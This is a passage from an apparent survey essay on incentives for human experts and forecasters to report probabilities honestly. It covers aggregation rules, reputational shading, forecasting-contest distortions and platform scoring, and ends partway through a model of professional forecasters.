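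Both results suit advisers who share the same information. Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2009), in *Aggregation of expert opinions*, consider experts who each hold a different piece of evidence. To make honesty worthwhile, their decision-maker commits in advance to decisions that differ from those he would otherwise think best. If the experts are numerous or their evidence is accurate, he needs to distort his decisions only slightly because, roughly speaking, an expert who can hardly affect the outcome needs little inducement to be honest. An earlier version, *Aggregation of expert opinions* (2005), adds that small groups of experts cannot manipulate these schemes. But a panel of five is small, and a regulator may find it hard to justify even a slightly wrong decision about a catastrophe.

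### Experts who report a range

So far each expert has had an exact credence. Suppose instead that an expert believes the probability is between 40% and 60% and can't narrow it down. How should the decision-maker pay her so that she reports that range?

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, first prove a negative result, similar to several earlier ones. They require that, whichever probability in her range is correct, the expert does at least as well by stating her range as by stating anything else. The only payment schemes that satisfy this pay the same for every report, so a useless answer earns as much as a precise and correct one. An expert with no idea at all has a range of 0–100%, so she must do at least as well by saying "0–100%" as by saying "2%", even if 2% is correct. An expert whose credence is exactly 2% must do at least as well by saying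 "2%" as by saying "0–100%". The two reports therefore earn the same on average when the probability is 2%. The same argument works for every other probability, including 0% and 100%, where the outcome is certain, and for every other range.

One report may pay the expert better if 40% is correct and another if 60% is, and she has no way to weigh these possibilities. The decision-maker who receives her range has a similar problem, because he must choose whether to act on its middle, its worst case or something else. In Singh and colleagues' scheme, he announces his method before she reports and pays her a share of whatever he gains from his decision, possibly with a fixed fee. She can then apply his method to her own range. If she reports honestly, he will take the decision that is best by that method, so no other report can earn her more by the same measure.

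Other reports can earn her just as much, though. If he always uses the midpoint, "exactly 50%" leads to the same decision as "40–60%", so she has no reason to reveal how unsure she is. Singh and colleagues solve this by having him choose the method at random after she reports. He tells her the odds in advance, because without them she again couldn't compare reports. For instance, he might say he will pick a point in her range at random, with every point equally likely.

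The Brier score shows why this works. Suppose she misstates the lower end of her range by d and the upper end by e. If he always uses the midpoint, the extra penalty she expects is ((d + e)/2)², which is zero whenever the two errors cancel, as they do when she says 50%. If he picks the point at random, it is

(d² + de + e²)/3,

which is zero only when both errors are zero. Saying "exactly 50%" now costs her about 0.0033. The formula also penalises deliberate vagueness, since an expert whose credence is exactly 2% would lose by claiming "0.1–10%".

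Singh and colleagues simulated the 40–60% case and found the same pattern. But their guarantee holds only if each probability has its own best decision. A body that can only order the measure or not will make the same decision at 6% as at 60%, so it could not give an expert a reason to report one rather than the other. As with the Brier score, the scheme also works only if the outcome becomes known and the expert has no other stake.

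### The price of rules that nobody can manipulate

Suppose the fifth expert is the only one who has inspected the dam, and what she saw raised her credence from 8% to 60%. The average rises to 14.2%, and the body acts. The median stays at 3% however alarmed she is, which protects the body when she is exaggerating but harms it when she is right. Renault and Trannoy similarly object that majority voting can ignore a minority completely.

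Even honest reports can mislead a body that combines them in the usual ways. Piccione and Rubinstein observe in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people fail to recognise how strong two weak signals of a rare event are together. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each finds independent evidence that raises her credence to 8%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should believe about 43%, but the average, the median and the highest report are all 8%. If the original five experts had all started at 1% and had independent evidence, the correct combined probability would be about 74%. Real experts share much of their evidence, so the right figure is usually far lower than that, but it can easily be higher than any of their reports. A body that tried to allow for this by multiplying the evidence together would give each expert more influence, and therefore more to gain by exaggerating.

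Moulin's theorem leaves some choice between the median and the highest report. With three phantoms at 100% and one at 0%, the result is the second-highest report, which is 5% in the five-expert example, so the body orders the measure. An expert who wants the panel's figure to be near her own still never gains by misreporting. Action requires two reports of at least 5%, so one expert cannot trigger it alone, whether she is exaggerating or has seen the crack in the dam. The rule seems reasonable for a body that fears missing a disaster more than paying for a needless precaution.

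The expert who inspected the dam can also describe what she saw before anyone reports a number. If she convinces two of her colleagues, the median will move. An expert who wants to exaggerate can try the same thing, but she would have to invent evidence and not just a number, and her colleagues may be able to check it.

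## Why would an expert with no stake in the decision still shade the number?

In economics, *reputational cheap talk* is cheap talk by an adviser who cares only about being thought well informed. Such an adviser usually has a reason to misreport, even though one might expect accurate forecasts to earn her a good reputation.

### Why a trusted expert moves towards prior opinion

Suppose a hydrologist must forecast how far a river's highest level next winter will exceed its usual peak. Call the answer x, in metres. In the model that Ottaviani and Sørensen use, everyone starts with the same belief about x, a bell curve with mean μ and *precision* ν (one divided by the variance). The hydrologist also has private evidence, a signal s, which equals x plus a random error of precision τ. Neither she nor her audience knows how good she is, but better experts tend to make smaller errors. Her best estimate,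 and so her honest forecast, is

h(s) = (τs + νμ)/(τ + ν),

which is an average of her signal and the prior mean, weighted by their precisions. Let μ be 0 and let τ and ν both be 1. If her signal is 2, she honestly expects the river to rise 1 metre above its usual peak.

If her audience trusts her, it can reverse this calculation and infer from a report of 1 that her signal was 2. When the winter is over, it will compare that 2 with the actual level. She expects the level to be about 1, so she expects her signal to look about a metre off. She would rather seem to have received a signal of 1, her own best estimate. An honest expert with that signal would report 0.5, so she reports 0.5. This reduces the average squared gap she expects between her supposed signal and the outcome from 1.5 to 0.5.

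An expert is tempted to shade her number because the audience judges the evidence behind her forecast, not the forecast itself. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that if the audience could commit to judging her only by the distance between her forecast and the outcome, she would do best to say "1". That commitment is hard to keep because, once the outcome is known, anyone who wants to learn how good her information is will do better by inferring her signal from the forecast.

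### Why only the direction gets through

Shading stops working once the audience expects it. If people know the expert reports a quarter of her signal, they hear "0.5" and infer a signal of 2. She would then want to say 0.25, and if they expected that, 0.125. No reporting rule that reveals her exact signal can be an equilibrium, because she would always prefer the audience to infer a signal closer to the prior mean.

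Ottaviani and Sørensen show that there is an equilibrium in which the expert says only "higher than usual" or "lower than usual". When her information points to a high river, she expects "higher" to look better afterwards, so she says it. The audience's best estimate after "higher" is about 0.56 metres above usual, whether her own is 0.1 or 1.5. The audience isn't misled on average, but it loses information. Honest forecasts would halve its average squared error, while these two reports cut it by about a third.

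In *Professional advice* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen study a different model, in which the expert's signal can vary continuously in strength. In equilibrium, she can convey at most two distinct messages, so she can tell the audience the direction of her evidence but not its strength. If prior opinion is concentrated enough on one answer, she cannot convey even the direction, because she would want to lean the same way whatever she had seen.

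### Following colleagues

In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled two managers who speak in turn and each want to look able. They assumed that able people tend to see the same thing, because they see the truth, whereas the errors of less able people are unrelated. If the second manager contradicts the first, this suggests that at least one of them is less able, so she may agree even when her own evidence points the other way.

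In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts can be dishonest even with no stake in the decision. In their simplest case, the evidence points to either "yes" or "no", and the audience later learns the answer. The expert is willing to report honestly only if, given her evidence, the answer it points to is at least as likely as the other. Otherwise she is more likely to look right if she pretends her evidence pointed the other way.

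Suppose each expert's evidence is right 75% of the time and the probability of "yes" starts at 50%. If the first two experts say "yes", the probability rises to 90%. A third expert whose evidence points to "no" still puts "yes" at 75%, so she says "yes" too. She would have said "yes" whatever her evidence, so nobody learns anything from her report, and the fourth expert is in the same position. Twenty experts could agree on the evidence of two, with one chance in ten that both were wrong. *Professional advice* contains a general result of this kind, in which the experts stop revealing anything while the answer is still in doubt. Collecting reports separately would prevent this chain, but it would not help if all the experts began with the same strong opinion.

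Concern for reputation can also make an expert stick to her own earlier forecast. In *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026), experts forecast twice, and the less able ones are tempted to repeat their first answer when new evidence contradicts it. Hearing that a colleague agrees can strengthen the temptation. Lukyanov finds conditions under which a panel's organiser should disclose some agreements and no disagreements before the experts revise. In his example, though, this yields only about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure.

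### A laboratory test

These ideas are hard to test on working forecasters because researchers rarely know what the forecasters privately believed. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment in which the researchers supplied the evidence. The 94 participants, at Bocconi University in Milan, played as reporters or evaluators. A computer drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns. Each ball had a coloured shell, which only the reporter could see, and a hidden core. In the informative urn, the shell and core were always the same colour. In the other, the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's.

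Reporters who drew an orange shell could report it truthfully or claim it was blue. Those who drew a blue shell had to report blue. The evaluator then saw the report and the core, and stated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned up to €1 a round in proportion to that probability, so she was paid only for seeming well informed. Participants played 64 rounds and changed partners between rounds.

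The experimenters varied how predictable the core was. When 60% of cores were blue, a core with an orange shell had a 67% chance of being orange, so honest reporting could be an equilibrium. When 80% were blue, that chance was only 43%, and theory predicts that reporters will always say "blue".

Among participants who had already played 16 rounds with the same odds, reporters were truthful 49% of the time with 60% blue cores and 37% of the time with 80%. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but reporters lied far more than they needed to with 60% blue cores, where honesty would have earned them about two cents more per round. With 80%, lying earned them about ten cents more. Roughly 41% of reporters lied most of the time under both conditions, and 30% were mostly truthful under both. Meloso and colleagues contrast these results with experiments on advisers who have a stake,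 such as Cai and Wang's, in which senders usually reveal more than they would in equilibrium.

Reporters may have lied partly because they did not expect evaluators to trust them. When 47 new participants faced a computer that believed every report, truthfulness rose by 17 percentage points with 60% blue cores but did not change with 80%. With 80% blue cores, human evaluators gave a reporter who had wrongly said "blue" a 30% chance of being informed on average, but the correct figure was 44%, given how often reporters lied.

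Reporters could lie only towards the more likely colour, so the experiment could not have detected a wish to stand out by claiming the unlikely one.

### Rare disasters

The same set-up applies to a disaster with a prior probability of 2%. Suppose an expert is equally likely to be well informed, with evidence that is always right, or ignorant, with evidence no better than a coin toss. If her evidence points to disaster, her credence in it is 5.8%. The regulator would want to know this, because he acts above 5%. The table shows the probability that an audience expecting honesty would afterwards assign to her being well informed.

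| Her report | Disaster happens | No disaster | Nobody learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | 67% | 0% | 4% |
| No evidence of danger | 0% | 67% | 66% |

If the audience will learn the outcome, the expert expects a score of about 4% for reporting honestly and 63% for denying that she has seen anything. If it never will, the figures are 4% and 66%. An audience that cannot check the outcome can only compare her with prior opinion. But checking hardly helps when the event is a rare disaster, because the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. Stating the probability as a number doesn't protect her either, because anyone who hears "5.8%" can work out what evidence she saw.

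These figures depend heavily on how the audience imagines an ignorant expert. Here ignorant experts see signs of disaster half the time, so an alarm suggests ignorance. If the audience instead thought that ignorant experts raised alarms only 2% of the time, as often as disasters occur, an alarm would not count against an expert. Her credence on seeing danger would be 51%, because her evidence would be much more reliable, and she would do best to report it. The model therefore predicts that experts on a subject known for false alarms have the strongest reason to understate, but it does not show whether real experts on catastrophes do so.

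### When reputation rewards the bolder claim

Concern for reputation can push experts away from the accepted view. Ottaviani and Sørensen's hydrologist doesn't know how good she is, but an expert who does may exaggerate to signal her ability. Better-informed experts rely more on their own evidence, so their honest forecasts tend to lie further from prior opinion. A prize for the single best forecast also rewards bold claims.

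Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model a different way the audience can respond to reputation. A judge must choose between an expert who knows the truth, a number between −1 and 1, and a quack who knows nothing. Each wants only to be chosen. The judge has rough evidence of his own and can rule out claims too far from it. If he can rule out one speaker's claim, he chooses the other speaker. If he can rule out neither claim and the quack has picked a number at random, he cannot tell the speakers apart and loses nothing by choosing either.

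If the judge tossed a coin when both speakers were plausible, the quack would do best to make moderate claims, because the judge's evidence is less likely to rule them out. This would bring back the pull towards the expected that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe. The judge can exactly cancel the advantage of moderation by favouring the more extreme claim to the right degree. The quack then has no reason to prefer moderate numbers, and the expert does best to tell the truth, since a false claim is more likely to clash with the judge's evidence. If that evidence is accurate to within 0.5, for example, the judge can choose the more extreme of two plausible speakers with a probability that rises from 50% for claims near 0 to 83% for claims at either end. He then picks the expert 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other equilibrium, and no more elaborate form of debate, would do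 better for him.

Their result differs from Ottaviani and Sørensen's because being chosen is different from being well thought of. A judge who thinks two speakers equally credible can still decide which to hire. But because he is indifferent, he has no incentive to favor one of them by the right amount, and there are also equilibria in which he learns nothing. The method also requires him to have evidence of his own, so a regulator who cannot tell a plausible estimate of a catastrophe from an implausible one could not use it. If he simply rewarded the more alarming expert, he would invite exaggeration.

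Reputational incentives may also change over a career. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, study an expert who recommends either a safe option, whose outcome tells nobody anything about her, or a risky one that will visibly succeed or fail. She recommends the risky option only if its probability of success is at least

L/(G + L),

where G is what a success would add to her standing and L is what a failure would take away. If a failure costs her as much as a success gains, she needs a probability of 50%, but if it costs three times as much she needs 75%. The threshold rises with reputation if eminent experts have relatively more to lose, which is plausible because they have little room to rise. Lukyanov and Vlasova's condition may not hold everywhere, and they give counterexamples. Ottaviani and Sørensen's reasoning suggests the opposite pattern, since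 older experts are likelier to know their own ability and so to exaggerate.

An expert's incentive to shade a warning depends on which choice could be shown to be wrong. A volcanologist will be visibly wrong if she calls for an evacuation and the volcano stays quiet, or if she says nothing and it erupts. For a disaster that may be a century away, neither choice will be proved wrong in her lifetime, and the model gives her little reason to hold back a warning.

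### Seeming impartial

An expert may also shade the number because she worries about being thought biased. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), the adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker suspects that she might favour one decision regardless of the facts. This matters to her because she wants him to listen to her in future.

Suppose the regulator thinks that one adviser in ten is a zealot who always warns of disaster, and that the others warn only when they see real danger, which is one time in ten. If an adviser warns him, he will think there is a 53% chance that she is a zealot. If she reassures him instead, he will know she isn't one. An honest adviser who sees danger may therefore keep quiet about it so that he will believe her next time. Morris shows that if she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information in equilibrium.

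The adviser in this model means well but misreports because she values her future influence. This motive makes sense if she expects to give many similar warnings, but much less sense if she is warning of a catastrophe that would leave no later decisions to influence. The direction of the distortion depends on which bias the audience suspects. If people think industry pays experts, an honest expert might avoid giving a true reassurance. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) describes circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take an unpopular position for the sake of their reputation.

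### Admitting ignorance

Even the most qualified experts may not know which policies will succeed, and those who care about seeming competent may be reluctant to admit it, as Backus and Little (2020) point out in *I Don't Know*. They find that checking whether a question was answerable does more to encourage experts to admit they don't know than checking whether their answer was right.

Suppose half of all experts are competent and only one yes-or-no question in four is answerable. Competent experts know the answer when there is one, and know when there isn't. The others never know either. If the audience expects experts to be honest, and can check answers but not whether a question was answerable, it will think an expert who says "I don't know" has a 43% chance of being competent. An expert who guesses has an even chance of being right. The audience will be sure she is competent if she is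 right and sure she isn't if she is wrong, so on average it will give her a 50% chance of being competent. An expert who wants to seem competent will therefore bluff, even if she is competent and knows the question is unanswerable.

Now suppose the audience checks only whether the question was answerable. If it was unanswerable, a competent expert who guesses exposes herself as a bluffer, while if she admits ignorance the audience puts the chance that she is competent at 50%. For an incompetent expert, that estimate averages 37.5% if she admits ignorance and only 25% if she guesses, because most of the questions are unanswerable. Both now prefer to say "I don't know".

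This kind of check could be particularly useful for catastrophic risks, because reviewers don't have to wait to see whether the catastrophe happens. They could ask whether any available evidence would justify a figure such as "0.3% this century", and mark down experts who gave one without such evidence. The reviewers would probably be experts in the same field, though, and some may have published figures of their own.

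## When does competition push forecasters to extremes?

Although an expert who wants to seem well informed usually has a reason to stay near prior opinion, one who wants to win a prize for the best forecast has a reason to move away from it, because she cannot beat her rivals by making the same forecast.

Outside the laboratory, according to Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, organisers rarely pay every forecaster by a proper score. They usually rank the forecasters and reward those at the top, partly because one large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on geopolitical questions, gave its top 2% the title "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

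### A prize for the best probability

Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 60% chance of happening. The one with the best Brier score wins a prize, and a random draw breaks ties. If all ten report 60%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one reports 61% instead, she has the best score whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 60%. This is true even though she knows no more than her rivals and her expected score is slightly worse.

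A forecaster can gain by exaggerating even when her rivals disagree with her. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91% while her rival stays honest, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

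Most forecasters presumably care about accuracy as well as winning. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who receive a proper score and also value beating each other. It finds that they should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%. Even a small bonus for winning can be enough to tempt them. Suppose each earns £1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²), where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both believe the probability is 2%, and one of them reports that. If the other reports 1%, she loses 10p on average but raises her chance of winning from 50% to 98%, which is worthwhile for any bonus above about 21p. For a smaller bonus, she could report 1.9%, which costs her a tenth of a penny on average. The paper also shows how a decision-maker can correct for the exaggeration,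 though he would need some idea of how much the forecasters care about winning.

### A crowd at zero

Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that a disaster has a 2% chance of happening. If 99 of them say 2%, the last can say 1% and win 98% of the time. The others can then go lower too, until everyone says zero and each has a 1% chance of winning. But a forecaster who says 1% when all the others say zero wins outright if the disaster happens, so her chance is 2%. A second forecaster can beat her by saying 2%, and the highest forecast keeps rising until it reaches 100%.

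| Forecasters who say 100% | Chance of winning for each of them | Chance for each of those who say 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00% |
| 1 | 2.00% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 0.67% | 1.01% |

When two forecasters report 100% and 98 report zero, nobody gains by switching. That includes switching to the honest report of 2%, which is never the closest. Only the winner gets a prize, so if the disaster happens, a forecaster who said zero does no worse than one who said 1%.

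The average of the 100 reports is still 2%, but the median is zero and the highest is 100%. A regulator who used the median would never detect a risk, and one who used the highest report would treat the event as certain. Averaging therefore handles this kind of misreporting best, although it is the easiest of the three for a single expert with a stake to manipulate by small amounts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a related 2013 result that the simple average of forecasts is more accurate when contestants try to win than when they report honestly. They add that more refined averages usually beat the simple one and can make use of honest reports.

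### A prize for the closest number

Forecasters often compete to predict a quantity, such as next year's economic growth. Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed a contest with a very large number of entrants, in which the closest forecast wins. If the hydrologist from the previous section enters this contest against rivals whose private signals are as precise as hers, the honest weight on her signal is still τ/(τ + ν), where τ is the precision of the signal and ν is the precision of the prior.

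Her chance of winning depends on how likely her number is to be right and on how many rivals will have chosen it. Suppose each rival reports C times his signal. If the river's peak turns out to be c, the density of rivals at exactly c is proportional to

exp(−τ(1 − C)²c²/2C²),

which is highest at zero, where prior opinion lies. If she moves a little further from zero than her honest forecast, she hardly reduces her chance of being right, but she has noticeably fewer rivals to share the prize with. Maximising the ratio of the two, and requiring that she end up using the same weight C as everyone else, gives

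νC² = τ(1 − C), or C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/2ν.

This is always more than the honest weight. In the earlier example, with τ = ν = 1 and a signal of 2 metres, her honest forecast was 1 metre. If all her rivals were honest, her best forecast would be 2 metres. In equilibrium she forecasts about 1.24 metres, because her rivals also exaggerate, which spreads out their forecasts and leaves her less to gain by differing from them.

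The effect is greatest when the forecasters know very little. If each signal is only a hundredth as precise as the prior, the honest weight on the signal is about 1% and the contest weight about 9.5%. Honest forecasts would lie close together, but contest forecasts would be scattered almost as widely as the river's actual peaks. An onlooker might think the experts had strong, conflicting evidence when they had almost none.

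An audience that understands the contest can undo the exaggeration. If it hears a forecast of 1.24 and knows that C is 0.618, it can work out that the signal was 2. Contest forecasts therefore mislead only people who take them literally, while the reputational forecasts described earlier lose information for everyone.

### Forecasting websites

Some contestants openly choose their forecasts to win. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to predict American college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which won prizes.

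Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, estimated how much forecasters gain from such tactics. They simulated a five-question tournament with 30 ordinary forecasters and one who always knew the correct probability distribution. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly, 16.2% when she distorted her forecast on one question, and 17.3% when she distorted two. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they come from the best of many distortions tried, and with 5,000 runs chance could shift each result by about half a percentage point. The advantage of distorting a single question shrank considerably once the tournament had more than about ten questions.

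In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful group was skilled forecasters who changed their answer closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Honest skilled forecasters reached the top five less often than unskilled ones. The exact ranking depends on the mixture of forecasters that Sempere and Lawsen assumed.

They also found a fault in the scoring of Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. The site averages a forecaster's Brier scores over the days on which she had a forecast, and multiplies the result by the share of the question's open days that those days make up. If a question asks whether something will happen within a year, and it happens after two weeks, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole score. If it never happens, they make up only 2/52 of the score. Suppose the event has a 10% chance of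 happening at the end of the first two weeks and no chance after that. A forecaster who reports p for two weeks and zero afterwards expects a penalty of

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is smallest when p is about 74%. With a credence of 2% she would do best to report 35%. Sempere and Lawsen say that for a 1% risk confined to the first day of a two-year question, the best report is 99.86%. They seem to have put 1 into their formula instead of 0.01, and the correct figure is about 88%. They add that the fault would have mattered if someone had asked about nuclear war at the start of the Cuban missile crisis.

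It is less clear that forecasters respond to this incentive. Sempere and Lawsen's evidence is one question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the early forecasts looked too high. They doubt that anyone did this deliberately. Good Judgment told them that it already knew of the problem, and that other participants in the original government-funded tournament had voted against correcting it. Its professional superforecasters use a separate platform with a proper score. But according to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, whose scoring rules date from August 2023, the public site still multiplies scores by the participation rate, and still generally closes questions about whether something will happen "before" or "by" a date as soon as it happens.

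Metaculus, another public forecasting site, already avoided this fault by giving a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date, but it had a problem with prizes. Sylvain reports in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* that a single user sometimes won more than 90% of a tournament's prize money under the formula Metaculus used until 2024. Metaculus now compares each forecaster's logarithmic score with the average of the others' on every question, adds up the differences, and divides the money in proportion to the square of the total. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain applied the new formula to past tournaments and found that the winner's average share would have fallen from 41% to 21%. Dividing the money in proportion to the unsquared total would have given everyone a very small share.

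Squaring still rewards risk, because the average of a squared total is the square of its mean plus its variance. Suppose a forecaster averages 10 points a question, with a standard deviation of 50. Over five independent questions, the squared mean of her total is 2,500 and the variance is 12,500, while over 100 questions they are 1,000,000 and 250,000. So she has much less to gain from gambling when there are many questions. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* accordingly calls the method "essentially proper" only for a sufficiently large number of independent questions. Metaculus also awards medals to the top performers in each tournament, so forecasters have a reason to care about rank regardless of the prize money.

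Some scoring systems have rewarded copying instead of exaggeration. In 2021 Metaculus ranked users by points they could accumulate by answering many questions. Lawsen, a top-50 forecaster there, thought someone who always repeated the community's median could reach the top 100 within months. Metaculus now often hides the community's forecast at first.

Competition also discourages forecasters from explaining their forecasts. A leading Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". If a panel wants the expert who inspected the dam to tell her colleagues what she saw, it should probably not make them compete with her for a prize.

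Scoring forecasters against the crowd also gives them little reward for accurate forecasts of unlikely disasters. Sempere mentions a 2020 question on whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail. If the crowd says 3% and a forecaster correctly says 0%, she beats it by only 0.0018 on the original Brier scale. If good forecasters usually beat the crowd by more than that, answering will lower her average, so she does better to skip the question.

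### Drawing lots for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest must involve chance to always make honesty the single best strategy. A forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, but without chance each report leads to one of a limited number of possible winners, so different reports must sometimes do equally well.

They therefore propose a lottery in which a better score buys better odds. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

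1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − the average of the others' scores),

where Rᵢ is her own score under a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 − (p − x)². These probabilities add up to 1. Nothing she reports affects the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which means being honest. Dividing each score by the total would not work, because the total depends on the outcome and she would have a reason to lean towards the less likely one.

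However, the lottery often picks someone other than the best forecaster. No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so among 100 forecasters even a perfect one loses at least 98% of the time. The incentive to be honest is also weak for rare events. If 99 forecasters report zero for a disaster that the last one thinks has a 2% chance, reporting 2% instead of zero raises her chance of winning from 1% to 1.0004%.

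For a single question with two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no contest that encourages honest reporting can reliably do better than a lottery weighted by the forecasters' scores. With many questions, they suggest holding a separate lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but this can take a very large number of questions when the events are rare. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 2% about every disaster on a list and another says 10%. The first wins each lottery with a probability of 50.3%, and would need about 40,000 independent questions to have a 90% chance of the prize. If both would report honestly without the lotteries, comparing their total Brier scores would pick the better one 94% of the time after only 20 questions.

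The method also requires that learning about one event would not change a forecaster's probability for another, which is unlikely for questions such as several about nuclear war. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) uses a weaker standard, under which a forecaster who wants to win may misstate her probability by no more than a fixed amount. That may be accurate enough for an election, but if the amount were two percentage points, a forecaster could report a 2% risk as zero.

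The lottery cannot use the logarithmic score because it has no lower limit, so it must use something like the Brier score, which handles very small probabilities poorly.

A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the platform for Good Judgment Open, told Lawsen and Sempere that the company had tried lotteries of this general kind and that they "seemed somewhat helpful". Lotteries can't remove the incentive to come first for prestige, so Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous.

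### Attention as a prize

Ottaviani and Sørensen think press coverage can work like a contest. The *Wall Street Journal* surveyed economic forecasters twice a year and typically ran an article about whoever had been most accurate. Most people find it easier to remember who came first than how large everyone's errors were, so forecasters who want publicity would care about their rank.

The evidence that competition leads forecasters to exaggerate is indirect. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite several studies in which stock analysts exaggerated their private information when forecasting company earnings, as contestants would. They acknowledge that analysts who know their own ability might do the same to show it off. They also cite a 1997 analysis by Stark, which found that forecasters in an anonymous survey faced incentives similar to those of forecasters in signed surveys. An anonymous forecast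 can't directly earn its author publicity, but forecasters may give the survey the same numbers they publish elsewhere.

These studies concern economic forecasts, which the press can check within a year or so. With catastrophes, journalists are more likely to notice an expert's alarming number when she announces it than to compare it with the outcome later. If so, she can win attention even if the disaster never happens, which gives her more reason to raise the alarm than the two forecasters in the example who said 100%.

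## Do professional forecasters shade their published forecasts?

Economists have looked for shading mainly in forecasts of growth, inflation, interest rates and company earnings, because many forecasters publish predictions of the same figures and the outcomes are known within a year or two. Theories of shading predict that forecasters who want to seem well informed will stay too close to prior opinion, while those who want to win a contest will move too far from it.

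### Honest forecasters can look like a herd

Cautious forecasts alone don't show that forecasters are herding, because honest forecasts also tend to be less extreme than the outcomes. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove this caution. Suppose a thousand hydrologists honestly forecast a river's peak, each using an independent signal as precise as the prior. The errors in their signals nearly cancel, but their average forecast is still only about half as far from the usual level as the actual peak is.

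A better test is whether information a forecaster had at the time predicts her errors. If she is honest and rational, it won't, because she will already have used it in her forecast. She always knows her own *revision*, the change since her last forecast of the same quantity. If her forecasts tend to be too high after she raises them, she is raising them too far.

In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas ran this test on US inflation forecasts made between 1970 and 2020 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of about 40 forecasters now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. When a forecaster raised her forecast by one percentage point, inflation was on average 0.2 points below her new forecast. When the average of all the forecasts rose by one point, inflation was on average 1.1 points above the new average. An honest group can produce this second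 result, as the hydrologists do, because no forecaster knows the group's average revision when she submits her own forecast.

The individual result is evidence against herding, since forecasters who shaded towards prior opinion would revise too little. But it does not show that forecasters misreport, because overconfidence could produce the same result. In the contest described earlier, the hydrologist whose honest forecast was 1 metre said 1.24. She would also say 1.24 if she were overconfident and thought the typical error in her signal was about a fifth smaller than it is, but then she would be reporting her actual credence.

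### Earlier evidence

In 1996 Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann tested a reputational theory on forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. In their model, less able forecasters imitate how able ones revise their forecasts, so any bias should be towards the revision patterns of the most accurate forecasters. They found a bias towards the patterns of the least accurate instead, and concluded that a psychological explanation fitted better.

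David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) studied twenty years of growth forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a survey that publishes its participants' names. They assumed that some employers pay forecasters for publicity as well as accuracy. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it, and those whose employers had most to gain from publicity departed furthest. Mitchell and Pearce, in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, report results from the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel consistent with independent forecasters making more extreme forecasts than those at financial institutions. It is harder to attribute differences between employers to overconfidence, unless overconfident people tend to start their own firms.

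Owen Lamont (2002) used *Business Week*'s annual surveys and found that forecasters became more radical, and less accurate, as they grew older and more established. This fits the idea that people with secure reputations risk less by standing out, and it goes against the prediction that eminent experts become more cautious. Older forecasters may also trust their own judgement more than they should.

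Studies of stock analysts have found similar evidence. Eric Zitzewitz (2001) found that US analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus when they forecast company earnings. Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati (2006) checked how often analysts' forecasts were too high. An honest analyst's forecast should be too high about half the time, whether it lies above or below the consensus and however much forecasts vary. The three found that forecasts above the consensus tended to be too high and those below it too low.

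### Private and shared information

These studies don't show whether forecasters exaggerate knowingly. Gemmi and Valchev (2026), in *Biased surveys*, try to settle this by separating information every forecaster has from information only one has. A forecaster who overreacts to news in general should overreact to both. One who wants to stand out should overreact to her own information and underreact to shared information, because her rivals will use the shared information too. These details come from their 2023 working paper of the same title.

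In their model, each forecaster wants to keep the following quantity small:

(report − outcome)² − λ(report − average report)².

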